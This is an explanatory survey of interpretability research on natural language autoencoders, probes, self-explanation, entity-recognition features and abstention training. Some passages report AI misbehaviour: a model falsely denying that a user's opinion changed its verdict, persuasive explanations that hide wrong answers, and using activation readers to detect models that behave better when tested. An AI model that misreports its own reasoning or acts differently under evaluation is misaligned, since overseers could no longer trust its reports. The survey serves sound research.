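The proposed remedy is to test each finding against a random baseline. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. They then randomise the network's weights B times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and calculate

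p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

In one example, linear probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using BERT's activations. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies.

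This does not show that BERT lacks the concept of a positive review. A word like "awful" indicates a review's sentiment, and enough of that information remains after random layers for a probe to find it. Comparing BERT with the random baseline shows how much training has added to what a probe can find.

### Describing activations in words

Explanations in plain English are the easiest to read and perhaps the easiest to believe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that produces them without labelled examples. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only that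 description and produces an estimate of the original activation.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns to guess the activations more accurately from the descriptions, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error to write descriptions that improve those guesses. This training does not require the descriptions to be readable, let alone true. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of text, then penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from that style. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

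Some of the descriptions' content does correspond to something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to make it about a mouse, then rebuilt the activation from both versions. When they added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activations, the model switched to a rhyme about a mouse or a house about half the time.

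Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, which a false description can also do. For example, the model was given a text about Korean historical records, and the NLA's description included a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. If the verbalizer includes this chronicle whenever a text concerns Korean history, the reconstructor will learn to map its name to the right activation, and training will reward the false claim.

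True information can also go unrewarded. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example in which an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The reconstructor's guess must also have length 1, so its lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Without a description, the four directions average to zero and the error is 2. A description that correctly narrows the choice to left or right still leaves two opposite directions, which also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The verbalizer gains nothing by including this fact. If a description does not mention something, the reason may be that mentioning it would not have improved the reconstruction.

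### How often the descriptions are wrong

Lek and colleagues used another language model to split each description into separate claims and check them against the text the model under study had read. They tested the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported by the text. In one example from their own NLAs, the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names.

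These percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. A correct claim about what the model will write next could count as unsupported because it isn't in the text yet. The descriptions were also informative enough that a language model, given only a description and ten possible continuations of the text, picked the real one at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

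Longer training does not seem to make the claims more accurate. In Anthropic's experiments on three Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and different ways of judging claims, so their results may not conflict.

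Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, in which the reconstructor gets both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy lies halfway between "up" and "right". A description that rules out "up" and "down" is then enough for the reconstructor to identify "right", so training rewards the verbalizer for ruling them out. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. It doesn't check claims against the text, so it can still reward false ones.

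Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did add such a check. After 500 steps of ordinary training, they trained their NLAs for 50 more steps with a reward for true claims about the text and a penalty for false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate. (When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.)

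However, the extra training made the NLAs worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activations. A concept's absence from the improved descriptions is therefore weaker evidence that the activations lack it, even though what the descriptions do contain is more trustworthy.

Ordinary training can also reduce sensitivity. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests rose over the first 100 steps, but some then fell even as reconstruction kept improving. One of the tests whose scores fell checked whether the description of a model's activations revealed when the book the model was reading had been written.

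### Making the change that an explanation predicts

An explanation of why a model did something implies that the model would have acted differently without the supposed cause. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this implication to test several explanation methods. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 responses it wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit of the result. The parameter names caused this error, since the model made it in only 1 of 30 responses when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

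The researchers built a large collection of such cases:

1. They ran Gemma 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations, and had another model flag unexpected behaviour.
2. An AI agent edited each flagged prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.
3. The researchers turned the results into claims that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They kept claims where the real change was at least 50 points (true) or at most 15 (false).
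4. A second model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It did this with the transcript alone, or with up to five uses of a tool that reads Gemma's activations.

The three tools were an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). After filtering out edits that were vague, were hard to reproduce or changed several things at once, the researchers had 1,294 claims left. Each score below is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

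| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for different numbers of tool uses, and after an overnight search for better prompts. Several of the researchers had helped to develop NLAs or activation oracles, so they had good reason to give the tools a fair test.

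The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between them for only three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

The predictor, Opus 4.8, seems to have treated this omission as evidence that the edit would have no effect. When using the NLA changed its answer, the new answer was "this edit will have no effect" more than 80% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. If edits are equally likely to matter or not, a prediction of "no effect" is wrong 27% of the time when Opus uses the transcript alone and 31% of the time when it also uses the NLA.

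In one case, Gemma had to write an introduction to a story headlined "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented a tale of secret charity. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" stopped this. The NLA's description at the word "Crew" mentioned a 1960s television show and nothing about charity, so Opus wrongly concluded that the word didn't matter. The same reasoning gave the right answer in another case, where Gemma's recommendation for building a chatbot was a model that cannot generate text. The descriptions never mentioned this limitation, so Opus correctly predicted that a reminder that chatbots must reply in natural language would make no difference.

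The study's null result has limits. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The study allowed tools only to read activations, since a tool that changed them would come close to running the experiment itself. It also had no positive control, meaning a tool known to help on this test. The same kinds of tool have helped researchers find hidden behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves traces that look out of place, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something already visible in the prompt.

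### Models that predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to answer such questions about themselves, Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. On new cases, both scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. On a larger set that included the vaguer cases, they did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. So a reader of the transcript can miss some of what is predictable, which leaves at least a little room for a better tool.

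The researchers then tried a kind of question that was not in the training. A user described a personal dispute, gave an opinion about who was at fault, and asked for the model's verdict. The model then had to predict whether its verdict would have been different without the user's opinion. The opinion had changed the verdict in half of the 300 cases.

| Model | Answered "yes" when the opinion had changed the verdict | Answered "yes" when it had not |
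|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% |

Before training, neither model's answer helped to show whether the opinion had influenced it, although the larger model's denials might have sounded reassuring. Even after training, the larger model denied being influenced in 89% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict. By the same calculation as before, its denial lowers the chance that it was influenced only from 50% to 47%.

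The trained models may not have been examining their own workings. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other model predicted its own. Earlier studies of this question used simpler tasks and had mixed results.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

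### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

People who read an explanation rarely test it by changing the input, so a good argument can persuade them whether or not the answer is right. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,000 ratings from people of how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were. The average rating rose when a language model argued for an answer and fell when it argued against it. The pattern was similar in 13,600 ratings by language models. The effect on people is notable because they should be able to judge common-sense questions without a machine's help.

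*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) looked more directly at trust in wrong answers. More than 200 people made decisions with help from an AI system, some with ordinary explanations and some with explanations designed to manipulate their trust. Most participants based their trust on the explanation itself. A convincing explanation can therefore hide that a model cannot answer a question.

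Training a model to give better-looking explanations can make this worse. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained classifiers to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs, and planted shortcuts such as a coloured square in the corner. Training methods that rewarded attribution maps for highlighting the clothing raised the share of attribution on it by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer predicted the right answer, these methods improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A different method, which also trained the classifiers on pictures showing only the clothing, improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Neither approach reliably made the maps more faithful.

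Penalising attributions in the skin-lesion experiment changed the network's behaviour much more, so this kind of training can change more than the explanations. But a map that highlights the right part of a picture is poor evidence that the training worked. Researchers have to test the classifier on pictures where the shortcut is missing or misleading.

### Explanations that are useful anyway

An explanation may be useful even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that people should treat a model's explanations of its own answers as arguments to evaluate. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. Researchers could test whether this helps by comparing the accuracy and speed of doctors' decisions with and without the explanations.

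Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to contradict this. The risk depends on whether the explanation is about the patient or the model. A doctor can check for a fever mentioned in the explanation by taking the patient's temperature, whether or not the fever influenced the model. But if the explanation implies that the model considered pneumonia and ruled it out, the doctor can't check that by examining the patient.

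NLAs can also be useful without being accurate in every detail. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The NLA descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before anything in the message suggested it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found translated questions paired with untranslated answers. The descriptions only had to suggest where to look, because the researchers could then check the data.

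Karvonen and colleagues doubt that researchers need an NLA for this. They gave two older Claude models a short account of the behaviour and asked for possible causes. One model included the right cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six. But the people who wrote the account already knew the cause, which may have made it easier to guess.

Bazzani and Mossing provide better evidence that NLAs can add information beyond a model's own answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations, produced by an NLA, than when it read the essays. It therefore held information about the writers that was missing from its direct answers, and anyone relying on those answers would have underestimated how much it held.

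### Testing a claim that something plays no part

Explanations often lead people to conclude that a factor played no role, even when the explanations don't say so. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. A reader would naturally assume that the order of the list didn't matter. But when the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

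Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could treat the lack of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence. One important use of NLAs is to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take descriptions at 50 random points in a transcript and count the model as aware if any description refers to a test. When they made the test scenarios more realistic, measured awareness fell, as they had predicted. Šekrst and Geld reply that it would also fall if the model only represented how artificial a prompt looks.

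Even if none of the 50 descriptions mentions a test, the NLA may have missed the model's awareness that it was being tested. Nobody knows how likely this is, because there is no independent record of when a model is aware. To show that this awareness did not influence the model's behaviour, researchers would have to increase or decrease the awareness and find that the behaviour stayed the same.

In the study of Gemma's coding error, the researchers did test a negative claim this way. The function appeared in the middle of a program that animates rain. To check whether the rest of the program caused the error, the researchers removed everything except the function, and the error rate went from 87% to 93%. Renaming the parameters served as a positive control. With 30 responses to each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points either way. The rest of the program was therefore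 not the main cause of the error, but it could have contributed up to about 8 points.

Removing a suspected cause does not always reveal its effect, as with the model that answers yes if either of two features is present. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which adding the cause does reveal its effect. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Setting B to 0 never changes the output, but setting B to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Before claiming that a model ignores something, researchers should therefore try both removing it where it is present and adding it where it is missing.

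## Internal signals that a model does not know something

A language model asked about a singer who does not exist may decline to answer or invent a biography. If it declines for invented singers but answers for real ones, its internal processing must differ between the two cases. Researchers who could read that difference directly would have a sign of the model's ignorance without having to search for each missing fact.

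### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signals that a model does not know something in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

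They then used existing sparse autoencoders to see which features were active at the last token of each name. Each feature got a score for how well it picked out unknown names:

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

Swapping the two shares gives the score for known names. To find features that worked for every kind of name, the researchers ranked each feature by its worst score across the four kinds. The best ones were in the middle layers. The top "unknown" feature in the smaller model responds to "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features were also active more often on 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, so they do not respond only to misspelled or invented names.

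To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat versions of the models by adding a feature's direction to the activations. Developers train these versions to decline some questions they cannot answer. Boosting the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline almost every question about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Effects in the larger model and in Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

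These pushes were about twice as large as the activations, so they show what the direction can do rather than what it normally does. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers edited the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The features came from dictionaries trained on the base model, the version before conversation training. Conversation training therefore seems to have linked refusals to a distinction the model already made.

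The features also affect recall. Some attention heads copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and they attend more strongly to known names. Boosting the "unknown" feature weakened this attention even when the name was known, and boosting the "known" feature strengthened it. But when the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" a player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and boosting either feature shifted its answer only a little.

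### A refusal that recognition switches off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. They seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "basketball".

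The mechanism resembles the encoded absences in image classifiers, where a constant source activates a neuron unless a detector turns it off. Claude declines to answer unless there is a signal of recognition, so it does not have to detect that a fact is missing. A false signal of recognition can therefore produce a false answer.

The researchers induced such an error by boosting the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport (in one case chess). They also found a natural example. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, the model had declined without any intervention.

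Some experiments did not fit the account. Boosting the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Many of the other effects appeared only at strengths well above the features' natural level, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Later tests

An informal replication, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, used the base model and found no default refusal, as one would expect if refusals come from conversation training. On the prompt about Batkin, the replication then boosted 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. At double strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%. This is weak evidence about recognition, because the features specific to Jordan presumably include some for basketball.

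Another result from the replication weakens the case for a shared recognition signal. The replication found 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. Removing them caused a drop of only 1.8%, compared with an average of 7.0% for removing 535 random features. The comparison is uneven because it removed five times as many random features, but the shared features do not seem to matter much for recalling an answer. They could still matter for refusals, which a base model has not learned to give.

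*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) is a larger study of twelve chat models from four families. It used the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented names. Probes read the activations at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. In the largest model of each family, a probe rated a random real name as more familiar than a random invented one 86% to 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names reached 79%. Spelling could therefore account for much of the apparent familiarity signal, but not all of it.

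Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B along a direction for familiarity, using questions about athletes. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random pushes of the same size never produced a refusal and often reduced the output to nonsense. These results, from a newer model, support Ferrando and colleagues' finding. However, Brzezinka applied the push throughout each answer, and notes that the experiment does not show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on this direction.

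### True, false or neither

A model can also lack grounds for judging whether a whole statement is true. Most probes for truth classify statements only as true or false, so they must give one of those labels even to a statement about a town the model has never encountered. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) asked whether models have a third internal signal for such cases.

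Researchers assembled 22,655 simple statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Of these, 6,252 contained invented words, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model could have learned whether these were true, so the researchers labelled them "neither".

The method trains one probe for each of the three labels. A statement about a city's location has no truth value until the country appears, so each probe reads every token and learns which ones help identify its label. The method then combines the three scores into probabilities. It uses a further set of labelled statements to set how many labels to return, so that they include the right one at a chosen rate. If it returns two labels, it could not rule out either.

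Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the method on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. It separated the three kinds of statement better than two-way probes or asking the models directly. It also transferred better from one subject to another, for example from cities to medicines. The two-way probes often classified invented statements as "true" or "false" with high confidence. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, which is evidence against a single scale with "unknown" in the middle.

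Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. But every "neither" statement contained invented words, so a probe that only detected unfamiliar words would have done just as well. A harder test would use real towns whose country the model had never learned. The study labels all statements about real towns true or false, although it gives Bissau as an example of a city that a model might never have encountered. The researchers acknowledge that the invented statements need further validation. Their steering experiments covered the direction for "true" but not the one for "neither", so it is also unclear whether the models use the third signal.

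### Confident answers despite the signal

A model can answer with confidence even when it has an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar. Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers from the largest model in each family, a quarter of them about invented names. Gemma-4-12B sometimes declined to answer. The other three models always answered, although probes could tell real names from invented ones in all of them. Gemma declined 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of those about real cities. This looks more like learned caution about biographies than a direct response to missing knowledge.

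*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) found a similar gap in the Pythia models, whose training text is searchable. A typical real name in the study appeared in that text hundreds of times, and a typical invented name appeared at most twice. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, probes distinguished real names from invented ones more than 90% of the time. A second probe could predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be specific or general.

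The models did not use one signal to adjust the other. If an invented name replaces the cyclist's in a prompt such as "Allan Peiper was born in", a cautious model could continue with "his hometown", but the Pythia models overwhelmingly named a specific place. The larger ones preferred a wrong specific answer even when the researchers offered correct general ones. There was little reason to expect caution, though, because Pythia was trained only to continue text, and the words after "was born in" usually name a place. Brzezinka's chat models are better evidence that a model can fail to act on the signal.

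### Gaps that a model cannot notice

Even a model that always acted on these signals would miss some gaps. The argument has two premises:

1. Any internal signal is computed from the model's activations, so two questions that produce the same activations produce the same signal.
2. A model that treats two different things as one has no difference in its activations that corresponds to the difference between them.

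It follows that no signal can mark the answers that this confusion makes wrong without also marking answers that happen to be right.

Suppose a model treats the two composers named Johann Strauss, father and son, as one person. It correctly answers "Johann Strauss" when asked who wrote the *Radetzky March*, but wrongly says yes when asked whether the same man wrote *The Blue Danube*, which is by the son. The name is equally familiar in both cases, and the model has no signal that it belongs to two people.

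The first premise is true by definition, but the second is rarely true without qualification, because two questions with different wording almost always produce different activations. A probe trained on answers that someone had marked right or wrong might find a pattern in those differences, but the marks would have to come from outside the model. The argument therefore applies more to what a model can notice unaided than to what researchers can detect with labelled examples.

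No internal signal can show that a fact has changed since a model's training ended. If a company moves its headquarters after that point, the model's correct answer about the location becomes wrong, but the same question still produces exactly the same activations.

The argument applies only to some kinds of gaps in a model's knowledge. It doesn't apply to an invented name such as Michael Batkin, because the name is unlike the ones the model has learned and the activations reflect this.

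A model may recognize a name but lack the fact it is asked for. Karpathy's name triggered recognition, although the model could not name one of his papers. A signal about the fact rather than the name might still help in such cases. Ferrando and colleagues found a possible signal of this kind in another small Gemma chat model, a feature that responds in ordinary text to phrases like "remains under investigation". They measured it just before the model answered, excluding questions the model declined to answer. The feature distinguished a random wrong answer from a random right one 73% of the time.

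The argument applies most strongly to confident false beliefs. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago. Because of this association, the model answers correctly about where he studied but incorrectly about where he was born.

To study such errors, they gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts about facts and blocked its attention to the name in each one. They counted an error as dependent on the name if blocking attention changed the output more than it did for an average right answer. There were 1,406 name-dependent errors and 7,381 others. The table shows how well several signals separated each kind from right answers, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

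| Signal | Errors that depend on the name | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person or thing named | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Some of this result comes from the sorting itself, which selects errors that use the name much as right answers do. The sorting is also only a rough test of belief, since an answer can depend on a name even if the model would not repeat that answer in other contexts. Still, the model was as confident in these errors as in its right answers. The probes did somewhat better than guessing, which fits the qualification to the second premise.

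Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to decline questions on which it had made errors that did not depend on the subject's name. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those with errors that depended on the name and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. Whether this model declined a question was therefore no evidence of whether it held a false belief. Errors that depended on the name were also far more common for popular subjects (14% of prompts) than for obscure ones (1%), and people probably ask about popular subjects more often.

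### Indirect cues

Comparing several answers can expose an error even when no internal signal marks it in any single answer. The model that merged the two composers might also give 1849 as the year Johann Strauss died and 1866 as the year he wrote *The Blue Danube*. In the informal replication, Gemma 2 2B completed a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" in English and "Dubai" in Arabic. Each was the model's top prediction, but they cannot both be right.

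The simplest comparison is to ask the same question many times. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a measure of how much the answers varied scored 0.88 at separating inconsistent errors from right answers, but only 0.46 for self-consistent errors. The low score is expected, since self-consistent errors are defined by answers that do not vary in meaning. However, as model size increased, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly.

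Scores for probes on the model's activations fell less, from 0.92 on inconsistent errors to 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Tan and colleagues raised the second figure to 0.87 by adding a probe on another model given the same question and answer. This helps because models often make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. But the extra information comes from outside the first model, and two models that learned the same popular misconception would probably both miss the error.

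Past error rates can help even when every comparison fails. On the most popular subjects in the study by Cheang and colleagues, 52% of Llama 3 8B's answers were right, 14% were errors that depended on the name and 34% were other errors. If a perfect detector removed the other errors, 14 of every 66 remaining answers, or about 21%, would still be wrong. A developer who knew this could have the model state 79% confidence in each remaining answer. The model would be calibrated on these questions as a group, although it could not identify which answers were false.

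To obtain such a rate, someone has to check a set of answers against the facts, and the rate may not hold for other questions. In Brzezinka's study, the share of right answers from the Polish model Bielik-11B ranged from 6% for the least viewed tenth of the real names to 68% for the most viewed tenth.

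## Training and testing models to abstain

A developer who knows how often a model is wrong still has to decide when it should answer. A 79% chance of being right is enough for a pub quiz but far too low for a drug dose. A scoring rule can reflect how sure a model should be before it answers, and developers use such rules both to train models to abstain and to test whether they do.

### When answering pays

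Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away L points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is more than 0 when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if its chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, if it is above 75%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. If abstaining earns *a* points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (*L* + *a*) / (1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty.

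Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess partly because most training and testing doesn't penalise wrong answers. They propose tests that penalise errors and tell the model the penalty in advance. Ravikumar (2026) makes a similar case in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, noting that four of the most widely used benchmarks give no points for abstaining. On one of them, MMLU, each question has four options, so a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores best will tend to keep one that guesses. Ravikumar also cites a study in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average.

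### Calibration without abstention

A model can use the threshold only if it can estimate p, so calibration matters. But a calibrated model may still never abstain. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving 90% confidence on half of them and 30% on the other half. It gets 45 of the first 50 right and 15 of the second 50. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it has given 40 wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it scores 60 − 120 = −60. If it had declined to answer the second half, it would have scored 45 − 15 = 30.

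A model can also abstain often and still be badly calibrated. Suppose another model declines 70 of the 100 questions, answers the other 30 with 95% confidence, and gets 18 right. Its confidence is 35 points too high, and with a penalty of 3 it would have scored higher by declining all 100.

Good abstention depends mostly on whether a model's confidence ranks its answers by how likely they are to be correct. A model whose stated confidence is always half the true probability is badly calibrated, but a developer who knows this can set the threshold at 37.5% instead of 75%, and the model will abstain exactly when it should.

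### Rewarding "I don't know"

The most direct way to teach abstention is to use the scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each training question, each reply gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested rewards for abstaining on two small models, IBM's Granite with 2 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion. They trained the models on about 8,000 questions. The main experiments used questions from Indian-style medical entrance exams, each with four possible answers plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and the reward for abstaining varied. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

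| Points for abstaining | Threshold | Granite (right / wrong / abstained) | Qwen3 (right / wrong / abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

In the first row, abstaining is never the better choice, because even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, and neither model abstained. In the last row, Qwen3 did much better than it would have by declining questions at random. Before training, and without the option to abstain, it got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. Declining a random 41% of questions would have left about 40% right and 19% wrong, but Qwen3 got 48% right and 10% wrong. It still lost nearly one right answer for every error it avoided. The test had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off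 by as much as 10 points.

Reinforcement learning can reward only replies that the model already produces occasionally. On a set of hard maths problems, Granite abstained in 0.03% of cases before reinforcement learning and never afterwards. Jha and colleagues then tried training it first to imitate a set of answers in which they had replaced a random 30% with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. It made fewer errors than the version that never abstained, but it was right on only 57% of the problems it answered, compared with 66% for the other version.

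### Collapse into always abstaining

Granite's 100% abstention rate was not the best response to its reward. When abstaining earned 0 points, Granite answered 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right. Answering them would have earned about 0.43 points each, more than the 0.3 it later got for declining them. (With so few questions, this is a rough estimate.)

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the Anchor to the Original Model* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a collapse can happen. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, and a model has a 95% chance of being right on half of the training questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.8 points on each easy question but loses 2.6 on each hard one, so answering everything loses 0.9 points per question on average. An ideal learner would keep answering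 the easy half. But the same parameters influence the decision to answer every question, so early training makes the model less willing to answer the easy questions too.

Once the model has almost stopped answering, little can bring it back. Let s be its probability of answering, produced by a score v through s = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). Training changes v in proportion to

s(1 − s) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

where m is the average score for answering this question. The second term in the brackets is the anchor, a standard part of such training that pulls the model back towards its original score v₀ with strength β. The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. The reward for a right answer and the pull of the anchor therefore fade together. Meanwhile the average reward climbs from a negative number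 towards 0, so to anyone watching the training curve the collapse looks like progress.

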